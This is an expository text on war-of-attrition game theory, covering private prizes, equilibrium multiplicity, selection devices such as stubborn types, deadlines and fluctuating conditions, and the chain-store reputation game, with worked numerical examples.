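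Hidden delay costs work the same way as hidden prizes. *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) notes that only the ratio of prize to cost, which is the player's strength, matters to a player. But a large private value doesn't always make a player strong. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023) studies people who each hope that someone else will pay for a public good. Those who value the good more lose more from every week without it, so they have higher delay costs and give way sooner.

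### How delay reveals strength

Waiting until week 5 instead of week 3 raises a player's chance of winning and its expected costs, and neither increase depends on the size of its prize. But the extra chance is worth more to a player with a larger prize. If the longer wait is worthwhile for a prize of 10, it is also worthwhile for a prize of 15, so higher types (those with larger prizes) never concede before lower ones. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero show in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (2026) that each type also has a single best time to concede, which rules out randomising.

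Economists call this sorting of hidden types *screening*. Each side becomes more pessimistic the longer the other stays, because players with small prizes leave first. If A and B use the same strategy, every type with a prize below 10 has conceded after a week and a half. A player whose opponent remains then knows that the opponent's prize is at least 10, and its average estimate of that prize rises from 20 to 25. After 7.7 weeks, the prize must be at least 20, and the estimate is 30.

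When payoffs are private, anyone who starts watching a standoff partway through needs to know how long it has already lasted. In this example, the expected remaining time is 6.7 weeks at the start, 10 weeks after 1.5 weeks, and 13.3 weeks after 7.7 weeks. In the mixed equilibrium with known payoffs, the expected remaining time never changes.

### The best time to stop

As before, a player gains by waiting a little longer as long as the player's prize times the opponent's concession rate exceeds the delay cost. If that cost is 1 a week, the best time to concede is when the player's prize v equals 1/λ(t), where λ(t) is the opponent's concession rate. With known payoffs, this equation held at every date for a single prize, but with private payoffs it holds at each date for a different type. Types with larger prizes still gain by waiting at that date, and types with smaller prizes have already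 conceded. This requires the concession rate to fall over time, which it does because the types that are quickest to give up leave first.

To find the waiting times, suppose both prizes follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and let y be the prize of the type that concedes at time t. Types below y have gone, so a share 1 − y of the opponent's types remains. As the marginal prize rises from y to y + dy, a fraction dy/(1 − y) of these remaining types concedes. The stopping condition says that this fraction must equal dt/y, so

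dt = y · dy/(1 − y).

Adding up from 0 to a player's own prize x gives its waiting time:

T(x) = −x − ln(1 − x).

A player with a prize of 0.5 waits 0.19 units of time, and one with a prize of 0.9 waits 1.40. The wait grows without limit as the prize approaches 1. For prizes between 0 and 40, we divide the prize by 40, apply the formula and multiply the answer by 40, which gives 1.5 weeks for B and 7.7 for A. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) give the version for any distribution that both players share, which replaces 1/(1 − y) with the distribution's hazard rate, the density of types at y divided by the share above y.

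### Hidden types in place of coin tosses

In the mixed equilibrium, players randomise at exact rates even though they gain nothing by doing so. Private payoffs explain the randomness better. Suppose everyone knows that both prizes are between 9 and 11, but each player knows only its own exactly. In the symmetric equilibrium, a player with a prize of 9 concedes at once, one with a prize of 10 waits 6.6 weeks, and one with 10.9 waits 31 weeks. The concession rate starts at 0.111 a week and falls towards 0.091, so it stays close to the 0.10 of the mixed equilibrium with both prizes at 10.

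Each player has a definite date for conceding and strictly prefers it to any other, but an observer who couldn't see the prizes would think the players were choosing their dates at random. Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, trace this reading of mixed strategies to Harsanyi and report that Milgrom and Weber proved the corresponding result for the symmetric war of attrition in 1985. As the private differences shrink, the distribution of concession times approaches that of the mixed equilibrium.

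The example also shows that a large difference in waiting times does not imply a large difference in prizes. The prizes of a player that waits 6.6 weeks and one that waits 31 weeks differ by only 9%.

### What the players gain and lose

In the symmetric equilibrium, the two players' expected total spending equals the expected value of the lower prize. Sorokin and Winter derive this as a benchmark for a model of international crises. With prizes between 0 and 40, the lower one averages 13.3 and the higher one, which the winner gets, averages 26.7. Before learning its prize, each player therefore expects to net 6.7, compared with zero in the mixed equilibrium with equal known prizes. A player that knows its prize is 20 expects to net 5, and one that knows its prize is 10 expects to net 1.25.

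Whether privacy makes the contest longer depends on the comparison. If each player knew only that its own prize averaged 20, it would behave as though the prize were exactly 20. The symmetric contest would then last ten weeks on average and consume the whole of that value. Telling each player its own prize in private cuts the average length to 6.7 weeks. A contest ends as soon as either side gives way, so the early exits of players who learn that their prize is small outweigh the longer waits of those who learn that theirs is large.

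In Sorokin and Winter's crisis model, fighting on risks a disaster in which both sides get nothing. They prove that when the two sides start with the same prospects, better private knowledge of their own stakes always makes a concession before the disaster more likely. If the sides start with unequal prospects and only one learns more, such a concession can become less likely.

Larger prizes don't have this benign effect. Sorokin and Winter consider a change that makes high prizes more common, lowering the chance of a prize below x from x to x². In the basic game, where prizes range from 0 to 1, this raises the average prize from 0.5 to 0.67, but the players' combined net gain falls from 0.33 to 0.27 because they fight for longer.

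### Unequal treatment of identical players

So far we have assumed that a player with a given prize waits equally long in either role, but the game doesn't require this. Nalebuff and Riley proved that a continuum of other equilibria exists, even when both players draw their prizes from the same distribution. As with the ownership rule, a visible difference such as age or colouring is enough to tell the roles apart, even if it affects nobody's payoff.

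When prize values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a single number γ indexes the family of equilibria, and γ = 1 gives the symmetric one. The table shows how long players wait before giving way when γ = 2.

| Prize | Symmetric equilibrium | Aggressive side, γ = 2 | Passive side, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 1.66 | 1.11 |

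When both players value the prize at 0.5, the aggressive one now waits 0.29 units of time and the passive one 0.12, and neither could do better by changing its own waiting time. The passive player leaves early because its opponent is slow to concede and waiting gains it little, while the aggressive player has reason to stay because its opponent concedes quickly. At time 0.29, the aggressive side concedes at a rate of 1.5 and the passive side at a rate of 2. A passive player must value the prize at 0.67 to wait as long as an aggressive player that values it at 0.5, so the prize sometimes goes to the player that values it less.

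This can reverse the result for A and B. With prizes between 0 and 40 and γ = 4 in B's favour, B is prepared to wait four weeks. A gives up after 2.7 weeks without making a mistake, even though its prize is twice B's and its delay cost is the same.

When γ is very large, the aggressive side almost always wins quickly. Nalebuff and Riley suggest that such equilibria could explain pecking orders among animals, though the order isn't absolute. An animal low in the order occasionally values the prize very highly, perhaps because it is starving, and mounts a serious challenge. In the ownership conventions with known payoffs, the owner never had to carry out its threat to wait a long time, so nothing kept that threat from shrinking. Here the aggressive animal sometimes does have to wait a long time, so it would lose by becoming less persistent.

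The multiplicity arises at the top of the range of prizes. The stopping condition determines how fast each side's waiting time rises with its prize, but not how the two sides' waiting times line up. Sorokin and Winter explain that requiring both sides' highest types to concede on the same date doesn't settle this in the ordinary game, because the highest types on both sides wait without limit, so every value of γ meets the requirement.

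### What the theory leaves open

Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero classify the equilibria by what the distribution of prizes leaves undetermined. Depending on the distribution, this is either the relative aggressiveness of the two sides, as in the uniform example, or the share of types that concede at once.

The difference depends on the weakest types. A player with a prize near zero will fight only if its opponent is conceding extremely fast. Suppose prizes can be arbitrarily small, and very small ones are reasonably common. If a block of player 1's types conceded at time zero, only types with sizeable prizes would remain. Player 1's remaining types would then have to concede so fast to keep player 2's weakest types fighting that none would last beyond the opening. So no such block can exist, and the equilibria differ only in how long each side holds out afterwards. Uniform prizes from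 0 to 1 meet these conditions, as do exponential prizes, for which small prizes are the most common and there is no maximum.

The test uses the hazard rate h(x) of the prize distribution. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero integrate h(x)/x from the bottom of the range to some point inside it. The free parameter is relative aggressiveness if the integral is infinite, and the share conceding at once if it is finite.

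The total is finite whenever every possible prize exceeds some positive minimum. If prizes lie between 9 and 11, for example, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 concedes immediately when its prize is below 10, which happens half the time. Player 2 never concedes at the start, and with a prize of 10 it waits 7.1 weeks. Similar equilibria exist in which any other share of player 1's types concedes immediately, and the two players' roles can be swapped. The symmetric equilibrium, in which neither player has a positive chance of conceding at the start, also still exists.

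If there is also no maximum prize, the asymmetry can be more extreme. In one of their examples, prizes follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, and half of all prizes exceed 2. In one equilibrium, player 1 concedes at once if its prize is below 2, and player 2 never concedes if its prize is 2 or more.

An analyst who knows the exact probability of each prize may therefore still be unable to predict whether a contest will usually end at the start. Those probabilities don't determine what the players expect of each other, just as the payoffs didn't when they were known.

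### Exit from a shrinking market

Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, describe a contest in which the payoffs do determine the outcome. Two firms share a market that may be too small for both. Each knows its own costs but not its rival's, and must decide when to leave for good if its rival hasn't already left. As time passes, each becomes more pessimistic, because a rival that is still there probably has low costs. The model's distinguishing feature is a chance that a firm's costs are low enough for it to stay forever, whatever its rival does.

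*War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010) uses a simplified version in a laboratory experiment. If we read the experiment's seconds as weeks, each firm takes in 100 a week while both are in the market, and a firm left alone takes in 400. The discount rate is 1% a week. In one treatment, a firm's weekly cost is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 460.

A firm with costs above 400 would lose money even as a monopolist, so it leaves immediately. A firm with costs below 100 makes a profit even while sharing the market, so it never leaves. The firms in between are in a war of attrition. A firm with costs of 250 loses 150 a week while it shares the market. If it were alone, it would earn 150 a week for ever, which is worth 15,000 at a weekly discount rate of 1%. It should leave when its rival's concession rate has fallen to 150/15,000, or 1% a week. Solving for all cost levels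 together shows that this happens in week 23. Firms with higher costs leave sooner, so the lower-cost firm survives.

There is only one equilibrium because firm 1 can no longer safely threaten never to leave. In the ordinary game the threat carried no risk, because firm 2 always left. Now there is a one in seven chance that firm 2 has costs below 100, in which case it stays. If firm 1 had costs of 250 and never left, it would risk losing 150 a week for ever, so it has to give up at some point.

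An equilibrium that favours one firm only slightly is also impossible. Suppose firm 1 is slightly slower to leave than firm 2 would be with the same costs. Firm 2 then has less reason to wait and leaves sooner, which gives firm 1 more reason to stay, and the gap widens. Li finds the same feedback in the public-good game. Eventually all the loss-making types of firm 2 would have left while some of firm 1's remained. A firm 2 still in the market would have to be profitable, so firm 1's remaining loss-making types should leave immediately. But then firm 2's last loss-making types should have waited a moment longer to have the market to themselves. In equilibrium, both firms must therefore run out of loss-making types at the same time, and when their costs follow the same distribution, this requires both to use the same exit rule.

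Myatt notes that the firms that never leave are rational, because they profit from staying. Some other methods of selecting one equilibrium rely on players who stay without any such reason. The more likely these firms are, the sooner the others give up. In Oprea and colleagues' other treatment, costs run from 95 to 405, so the chance of a permanently profitable rival is under 2%. A firm with costs of 250 then waits 30 weeks instead of 23.

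If every possible cost exceeded 100, sharing the market would always lose money and the continuum of equilibria would return. Uniqueness therefore depends on whether either rival could be making money while both remain in the market, which is a reasonable possibility in a declining industry with large differences in costs. Takahashi (2013), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, adapts the model to American cinemas losing customers to television in the 1950s, and argues that cinemas knew little about each other's rents and refreshment sales. But in a strike that halts all production, it is hard to see how both sides could profit from the standoff indefinitely, so the uniqueness result doesn't carry over.

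### Where an analysis goes wrong

The symmetric equilibrium has a convenient formula and gives the prize to the stronger player, but neither property is evidence that the players will follow it. Myatt complains in a footnote that many theorists concentrate on symmetric equilibria although real contests are usually at least slightly asymmetric. If the two sides hold different beliefs about each other, no symmetric equilibrium exists, and it is unclear why the players should settle on a nearly symmetric one.

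Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, finds that in a game with a distant deadline, the side believed to be weaker concedes quickly, even if the difference in beliefs is slight. The result depends on *perceived strength*, the distribution that the opponent believes a player's prize is drawn from, rather than on the player's actual prize.

A better procedure is to vary γ and see when the predicted loser changes. For A and B with prizes between 0 and 40, B loses unless γ exceeds 3 in its favour. The forecast that B will concede is therefore fairly reliable if nothing about the players' history or roles favours B, but poor if B has a reputation for never backing down.

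As in the mixed equilibrium, a long standoff can happen without either player acting irrationally at any point. In the symmetric uniform game, any player with a prize above about 0.8 plans to wait until it has spent more than the prize is worth. When both players have such prizes, which happens in about 4% of contests, the loser ends up spending more than its prize is worth.

Takahashi mentions the booksellers Borders and Barnes & Noble, which were losing trade to online shops and taking customers from each other. Borders made losses from 2006 until its bankruptcy in 2011, but between 2005 and 2009 it only cut its superstores from 528 to 511. Borders couldn't see how long Barnes & Noble could last, so keeping most of its stores open could have been a reasonable bet that its rival would close shops first, even though it looks like folly in hindsight.

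The length of a standoff can't distinguish these explanations, since a player that would never concede also produces a long one. Evidence about what the player knew is more useful. If a loss-making firm learns that its rival makes money even in a shared market, it has no prospect of outlasting that rival, so it must have some other reason if it stays.

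## Choosing among the equilibria

Predicting who will concede requires a reason to pick one equilibrium. Theorists usually look for one by adding a detail that the basic game leaves out, such as a small chance that a player will never concede or a date by which the contest must end. This can eliminate every equilibrium but one, though the predicted loser can depend on which detail is added.

### A small chance of stubbornness

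Suppose A and B each have a 5% chance of being a *stubborn type*, a player who never concedes. A union leader who has staked a career on a strike might be one. Otherwise the player is ordinary and has the usual payoffs. Each player knows its own type but not the other's. A player's *reputation* is the probability that the other player assigns to its being stubborn, given what has happened so far.

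Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1986), in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, add an "irrational" strategy for each player to a game with known payoffs, and find that this can leave a single equilibrium, in which the weaker player concedes immediately. The more impatient player counts as weaker, though the result also depends on how often each irrational strategy waits. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, and Levin assume that some players never concede, which makes the equilibrium easy to calculate.

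As before, an ordinary B is indifferent between waiting and conceding only if A concedes at a rate of 0.10 a week. B doesn't know which type of A it faces, so this has to be A's rate averaged over both types. The probability that A is still holding out after t weeks is then e^(−0.10t). The stubborn As, who make up 5% of the original total, are all still there. A's reputation after t weeks is therefore

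0.05 / e^(−0.10t) = 0.05 × e^(0.10t).

A's reputation grows at 10% a week, reaching 14% after ten weeks, 37% after twenty and 100% after thirty. By then every ordinary A has conceded. B concedes at a rate of only 0.05 a week, so its reputation grows half as fast and would take sixty weeks to go from 5% to 100%.

These two dates can't both be right, because both reputations must reach 100% on the same date. Suppose A's reputation reached 100% in week 30 while B might still be ordinary. An ordinary B would then know that A will never concede and would give up at once, so there would be a substantial chance of B conceding at that moment. An ordinary A would foresee this and refuse to concede in the days before, when a short wait might win the prize. But an ordinary B waits through those days only because A might concede, so B would have no reason to hold out until week 30.

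B can catch up only at the start, because concessions after that have to be spread smoothly over time. To reach 100% in week 30 at 5% a week, B's reputation must be about 22% just after the contest begins. It rises from 5% to 22% if enough ordinary Bs concede immediately, so that only 0.05/0.224, or 22%, of all Bs remain. B therefore concedes at once with probability 0.78. Levin's general formula for this probability, where z is the chance that a player is stubborn, is

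1 − z_B × z_A^(−λ_B/λ_A).

Here λ_A and λ_B are the players' own concession rates, so λ_B/λ_A is one-half. The table gives the results for several values of z, assuming z is the same for both players.

| Chance that each is stubborn | B concedes at once | Last date of any concession | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | week 16 | 69% | 27% |
| 5% | 78% | week 30 | 85% | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | week 46 | 93% | 7% |
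| 0.1% | 97% | week 69 | 98% | 2% |

In the remaining contests, both players are stubborn and neither ever concedes. If each player has a 5% chance of being stubborn, this happens in one contest out of 400.

The stronger player now usually wins, which reverses the paradox of the mixed equilibrium with known payoffs. An ordinary A expects to gain 0.78 × 20 ≈ 15.5, and an ordinary B expects nothing. A smaller chance of stubbornness makes B concede more often, because both reputations start further from 100% and the difference between their growth rates has longer to accumulate. B's reputation then needs a larger jump at the start to make up for it.

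If B doesn't concede at the start, however, A still concedes twice as fast as B from then on. So if nobody has conceded by week 3, the theory still predicts that A is more likely to give way first. Adding the stubborn types selects one of the equilibria that already existed between the two extremes, the one in which B concedes at time zero with probability 0.78.

### How much stubbornness would save B

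Abreu and Gul measure a player's weakness by the time its reputation would take to reach 100% without an initial jump, which is ln(1/z) divided by the player's concession rate. The player with the longer time has to concede with positive probability at the start. A's time is 30 weeks and B's is 60, but B's would be shorter if B were more likely to be stubborn. If A's chance of being stubborn stays at 5%, the two times are equal when B's chance is 22%. When B's chance is 40%, its time is only 18 weeks, and A concedes at the start with probability 0.69.

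This comparison causes problems when both players' chances of being stubborn are tiny. Suppose A is stubborn with probability one in 10,000 and B with probability one in 50. A concedes immediately with probability 3/4, even though its prize is twice B's and most people would describe both players as almost certainly ordinary. Gieczewski (2023) points out in *Evolving Wars of Attrition* that if one player might be stubborn and the other certainly isn't, the second must surrender immediately, however small the first player's chance of being stubborn. The prediction that B will concede therefore assumes that the two chances are roughly similar, and an analyst needs some evidence for that.

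Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero object that assuming some types fight for ever abandons game theory's focus on rational players. The objection doesn't apply to firms that profit even from a shared market, since staying in is rational for them. Abreu and Gul offer a more general defence. They argue that a slight initial probability of irrationality can become large after weeks of holding out, so it can matter far more than its initial size suggests.

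### When the players choose what to demand

So far the prize has been fixed. In bargaining, players also choose what to hold out for, which changes the result. Abreu and Gul consider two players dividing a pie. A stubborn type always demands the same share and rejects anything smaller. An ordinary player can imitate such a type or accept the other player's demand.

If the two demands add up to more than the pie, a war of attrition follows. An ordinary player that softens its demand even a little reveals that it is ordinary. Abreu and Gul show that if players can make offers frequently, a player known to be ordinary has to give in almost at once to an opponent who may be stubborn. A small compromise therefore leads to full concession, and this holds for almost any rule about who makes offers when.

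Suppose the pie is worth 100, both players discount at 1% a week and each demands 60. Conceding gives a player 40, so a player gains 20 if the other concedes first and loses 0.4 for each week spent waiting. Each concedes at a rate of 2% a week. If they are equally likely to be stubborn, neither concedes at the start, and each ordinary player expects 40. At least 20 of the 100 is wasted, however small the chance of stubbornness.

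A greedy demand weakens the player who makes it. When a player leaves less for its opponent, the opponent loses less by delaying its own concession, so the greedy player has to concede more slowly to keep the opponent indifferent. As a result, the greedy player's reputation also grows more slowly.

Suppose A discounts at 1% a week and B at 2%, and A demands two-thirds of the pie while B demands half.

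1. If B concedes, it gets 1/3, so its prize is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 and its delay cost is 0.02 × 1/3. A must concede at 4% a week to keep B indifferent.
2. If A concedes, it gets 1/2, so its prize is also 1/6 and its delay cost is 0.01 × 1/2. B must concede at 3% a week.
3. A's reputation grows faster than B's, so if they are equally likely to be stubborn, B has to concede with positive probability at the start. With a 1% chance each, this probability is 68%. With a chance of one in a million, it is 97%.

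A's reputation also grows faster if B demands any other share above one-third. A can therefore count on about two-thirds as stubbornness becomes very rare. By the same argument, B can count on one-third by demanding that much. Abreu and Gul find that when stubborn types make many different demands, the players' shares become inversely proportional to their discount rates, and delay disappears.

The conclusion depends on what kinds of stubborn types are possible. Abreu and Gul describe a player who always demands a certain share but would secretly accept 80% of that share. The opponent may then offer the 80%, and the outcome again depends on who can make offers and when. They also note that delay survives in a related model by Compte and Jehiel, even as stubbornness becomes rare. Here reputation lasts for only one contest; a player who faces more opponents later has additional reasons to protect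 it.

### A known last date

Backward induction is another way to choose, if everyone knows how long each player could still benefit from winning. Ghemawat and Nalebuff applied it in 1985 to two firms in a declining industry. In their model the larger firm leaves first, because it needs a larger market to cover its costs.

Suppose there is no discounting, and each firm loses 1 a week while both stay and would earn 2 a week alone. The market is shrinking, so the large firm could make money alone only until week 40, and the small firm until week 50.

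1. The large firm will leave by week 40 whatever its rival does. The small firm would then earn 20 in its last ten weeks, so from week 20 onwards it would rather wait than concede.
2. If the large firm is still there in week 20, it can't outlast its rival in time to make any money, so it leaves.
3. Knowing this, the small firm looks forward to thirty weeks alone, which are worth 60. It is therefore willing to stay from the beginning.
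4. The large firm leaves immediately.

The result doesn't require a gap as wide as ten weeks. If the small firm could last only until week 41, the same reasoning would show that it won't concede after week 38, then after week 32, then after week 14, and finally that it won't concede at all. In the earlier ice-cream example, both sellers had to stop on the same day and several equilibria survived. Giving one of them a slightly longer season would settle which one leaves.

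By this argument, the large firm might have to leave first even if it earns more each week than its rival, because only the order of their last profitable dates matters once the chain of reasoning begins.

But with a gap of one week, the large firm has to be confident about several rounds of its rival's reasoning, all of which depend on a single week's profit far in the future. It also has to know the dates. Décamps and colleagues report that Murto (2004) studied a version with random market conditions and found that the firm that looks more enduring may leave first. I would therefore give this argument much more weight for two leases with printed expiry dates than for two forecasts of a declining market.

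A limited budget is a similar constraint, but often only the player who holds it knows how much money is left. *Resource inequality in the war of attrition* examines this case. In the only equilibrium that survives its selection test, players with more resources always fight. Players with fewer resources also fight until their money runs out, hoping to look rich. If both budgets were public, the poorer player would have no reason to start fighting.

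### A distant deadline and perceived strength

When each player knows only the size of their own prize, a deadline can settle the outcome even if it is far away and affects both players equally. In Myatt's model, a coin toss awards the prize if both players are still holding out at the deadline. A threat to hold out that long is risky because the opponent may do the same, so only players with very large prizes would carry it out. Everyone else would rather concede.

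The winner is therefore likely to be the player whom others think more likely to have such a prize. Myatt works through an example in which the prizes follow exponential distributions. In the units used for A and B, others believe that A's prize averages 20 and B's averages 13.3, and the deadline is 200 weeks away. A B with the median prize, about 9, has a larger prize than A in 37% of contests but wins only 15% of them. It gives up in less than a week. If the deadline is 2,000 weeks away, its chance of winning falls to 8.5%, and that chance approaches zero as the deadline gets later.

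Myatt observes that because perceptions count for more than the real prize, players have an incentive to put effort into appearing to value it highly.

Uncertainty about a player usually makes that player stronger. Suppose others believe that A's prize averages 20 with a standard deviation of 3, and that B's averages 15 with a standard deviation of 6, both normally distributed. B's prize is probably smaller, but it is over a thousand times more likely than A's to exceed 35, so B's threat of an extremely long fight is more believable. If the deadline is distant enough, A concedes. A company with mediocre finances that keeps its accounts private may therefore do better than a rival with good finances that publishes them.

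Such differences seem hard to measure in practice, since they concern prizes that almost nobody has, but the results can be very sensitive to them. Suppose a tiny chance of stubbornness replaces the deadline, and that A's prize is uniformly distributed between 10 and 40 and B's between 5 and 40. From Myatt's formula, B concedes at the start in only about 11% of contests. In the rest, a B with a given prize holds out longer than an A with the same prize. If we raise A's maximum from 40 to 41, B concedes almost immediately in almost every contest as the chance of stubbornness goes to zero. An analyst who doesn't know the maximum to within 1 should therefore calculate the outcome for a realistic chance of stubbornness rather than rely on the limit.

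### Conditions that affect both sides alike

When market conditions fluctuate, the kind of randomisation allowed determines whether unequal firms can fight. Georgiadis and colleagues considered only exits spread smoothly over a range of conditions, while Décamps and colleagues also allowed exits at isolated points.

For example, suppose an index measures the state of the market. If neither firm expected its rival ever to leave, firm 1, whose assets would sell for less, would stay until the index fell to 50, while firm 2 would leave at 60. A firm randomises only at levels where it would be willing to leave even if it expected its rival to stay forever, so firm 1 stays while the index is between 50 and 60. Firm 2 will stay through that range only if firm 1 might leave at 50.

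If firms could spread their exits only smoothly, then below 50 both would have to be indifferent between staying and leaving. Reaching 50 would be worth no more to firm 2 than selling its assets, so it would leave at 60 without a fight.

In the equilibrium that Décamps and colleagues describe, firm 1 instead has some chance of leaving each time the index touches exactly 50. That level is therefore especially valuable to firm 2, which stays through the fifties in the hope that the index will fall to 50. Firm 1 is indifferent between leaving and staying at 50 because firm 2 is certain to leave at a lower level, perhaps 45. Décamps and colleagues show that ordinary randomisation turns into this behaviour as the market moves in smaller and smaller steps, so it is less artificial than it sounds.

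They also argue that an outsider could recognise such a fight from the two firms' stock-market values. These should move in opposite directions while the fight lasts, because one firm's position is strongest when the other is close to giving up.

We can't predict who will leave from either result. In each pure equilibrium of Georgiadis and colleagues' game, the loser is fixed in advance, but Gieczewski notes that the game has only one equilibrium if the players' incentives to fight differ substantially. Fluctuations that affect both sides alike are therefore of little help in predicting close contests, which are the ones a forecaster would most like to predict.

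### Conditions that favour one side

Gieczewski gets a more definite answer for cases where a change that helps one player also hurts the other. For example, one of two ride-sharing companies in a price war may take market share from the other, or a boycott may gain or lose public support. Both players see the current conditions but don't know how they will change.

The game then has a single equilibrium, in which neither player randomises. Each player concedes when conditions become bad enough for it. In the *disputed region* between the two concession points, both hold out because conditions may improve, and either may win.

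If conditions favour A so much that it makes money from the fight, A will stay for a long time and B must concede. The same is true with the roles reversed. Between these extremes, suppose there were two equilibria, and the disputed region in the second lay further towards conditions that favour B. A would face higher costs throughout that region, so it would be less willing to fight there than in the first equilibrium. A would therefore concede earlier than the second equilibrium requires, which rules that equilibrium out.

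For A and B, suppose that their weekly delay costs always add up to 2 but that random events shift them from one player to the other. At present each pays 1. They would be evenly matched if A's cost were 1.33 and B's 0.67, since each would then be paying one-fifteenth of its prize a week. We can use Gieczewski's formulas to see how much the costs have to fluctuate for B to fight:

- If the costs typically change by less than about 0.2 a week (measured by the standard deviation), B concedes immediately, because it would have to wait too long for its luck to turn.
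- If they typically change by 0.3, both hold out. B concedes if A's cost falls to 0.86, and A concedes if its own cost rises to 1.93. A wins 87% of the time.

B's decision to fight at the higher level is reasonable, because B loses about 1 a week in exchange for a chance of winning that could rise quickly.

If the players are equal and conditions change slowly, they still fight, but they waste less than in the mixed equilibrium. With prizes of 10 and delay costs of about 1 a week, the contest lasts two and a half weeks on average instead of five, and each player expects to gain 2.5 instead of nothing. When one player is clearly stronger and conditions change very slowly, the weaker one concedes at once, as also happens when each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type.

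Two of Gieczewski's assumptions need checking. Conditions must not tend to return to the middle, so the result may fail for a boycott if public anger reliably dies down. There must also be conditions so extreme that one player would enjoy fighting or be forced out. But changes in conditions need not always help one side at the other's expense. Gieczewski shows that if the size of the market and the firms' shares of it both vary, there is still only one equilibrium, and either firm may leave first.

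The players could test this explanation of a standoff against the reputational one. If A published accounts proving that it could never be driven out, a contest based on reputation would end, but one based on hopes of better conditions might continue, because nobody had doubted A's current finances.

### Do the devices need an upper limit on prizes?

Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) examine when selection devices work with private prizes. They study two devices. The first adds rare stubborn types. The second, from Amann and Leininger, makes the winner pay part of the cost of the time it had *planned* to stay, much like a company that has to build up its inventory before a price war. They prove that both devices lead to the same equations, so a theorist can use either.

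Their abstract states that the devices select one equilibrium if and only if prizes have an upper limit. That would mean neither device helps with the exponential distribution, which theorists often use. But Myatt finds a unique equilibrium with either device, whether or not there is a limit. Myatt's deadline version assumes that prizes have no limit, so that some players might always be willing to wait for the coin toss.

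The more general claim is correct. In a note in the appendix to their paper, Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero acknowledge that their proof contradicts the abstract, and that selection works for all the distributions they consider. Just as A's and B's reputations had to reach 100% together, the strongest ordinary types on both sides must give up at the same time. This determines the equilibrium whether or not prizes have a maximum.

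A second difference between the papers matters more for forecasting. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero assume that both players' prizes come from the same distribution, and the devices then select the symmetric equilibrium. Myatt allows the distributions to differ, so in the limit a tiny change in beliefs can turn an even contest into one where a player gives up immediately.

Outside the limit, small differences between the players have small effects. With a 5% chance of stubbornness on each side, two players who look almost alike will fight in almost the same way as two who look identical. An analyst should therefore decide how large the chance of stubbornness is, or how far away the deadline is, before using these results. Letting that chance go to zero simplifies the mathematics but exaggerates the advantage of the player who looks stronger.

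If small differences end most contests immediately, it is also hard to explain long standoffs, such as a 43-day shutdown between two visibly unequal parties. Myatt suggests that a player who looks weak may stay for a while because new information could reverse the players' perceived strengths. Players in Gieczewski's model delay for a similar reason, but the information concerns the contest's costs. I find this kind of explanation more convincing than the idea that the parties happened to be almost exactly equal.

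### Matching the device to the standoff

The table gives a rough guide to which device to use.

| What is known about the standoff | Device | Who is likely to concede |
|---|---|---|
| Either side might really never back down | Stubborn types | The player whose reputation would take longer to reach 100% |
| The players negotiate over shares, and many stubborn demands are possible | Stubborn types with a choice of demands | The player who demands too much for its patience |
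| Both sides know when each would stop benefiting from a victory | Backward induction | The player with the earlier date |
| Prizes are private and a common deadline is far away | Perceived strength | The player thought less likely to have a very large prize |
| Random events shift the advantage from one side to the other | Disputed region | The player against whom conditions turn |
| Random events affect both sides alike | Fluctuating payoffs | Unclear unless the sides differ substantially |

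More than one row may apply, and the results may conflict. Suppose B could benefit from a victory for ten weeks longer than A, although its prize is still only half as large. Backward induction then favours B, while equal chances of stubbornness favour A. The analyst would have to put the dates and the stubbornness into the same model, rather than count the devices on each side, and check whether the answer changes within the range of values consistent with the evidence.

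## Reading and using the record of past standoffs

An employer may hold out against one union because other unions are watching. If it concedes, the others will expect it to concede to them too, and its losses in later disputes may exceed the cost of the present strike. The employer faces a series of opponents, each of whom can see how the earlier contests went, whereas in the standoffs described above a reputation grew within a single contest.

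### Why a fight may prove nothing

Economists usually study this problem with the *chain-store game*, which Selten introduced in 1978. An incumbent firm has shops in several towns. In each town in turn, a different entrant decides whether to open a rival shop, and the incumbent then either concedes by sharing the market or fights by cutting its prices. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give these payoffs for a single town, where a is greater than 1 and b lies between 0 and 1:

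| | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent concedes | b | 0 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Let a be 2 and b be 1/2. A fight then lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1, and each entrant that stays out adds 2, so a fight that deterred even one later entrant would leave the incumbent better off.

Selten argued that fighting would deter no one. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen 2005) applies this argument to a market of 20 towns. In the last town, the incumbent has no later entrants to deter, so it concedes. In the 19th, a fight can't change what will happen in the 20th, so it also concedes. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every entrant comes in. Economists call this result the chain-store paradox because they expect real firms to fight early entrants.

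The argument works because everyone knows the incumbent's payoffs. A fight could influence later entrants only by changing what they believe about the incumbent, and they have nothing left to learn. They would also learn nothing from a fight if they knew that the incumbent enjoyed fighting. A fight is informative only if the entrants think the incumbent might be weak and a weak incumbent would sometimes have conceded at that point.

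### A 10% chance of toughness

Kreps and Wilson add a small chance that the incumbent is tough, meaning that it does better in the short run by fighting than by conceding. A tough incumbent always fights. A weak one has the payoffs in the table. Let p be the incumbent's reputation for toughness. With n towns left, including the present one, the entrant stays out if p is greater than bⁿ, enters if p is smaller, and stays out with probability 1/a if p equals bⁿ.

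Suppose there are 20 towns and the incumbent's reputation starts at 10%. If b is 1/2, the threshold is 6.25% with four towns left and 12.5% with three left.

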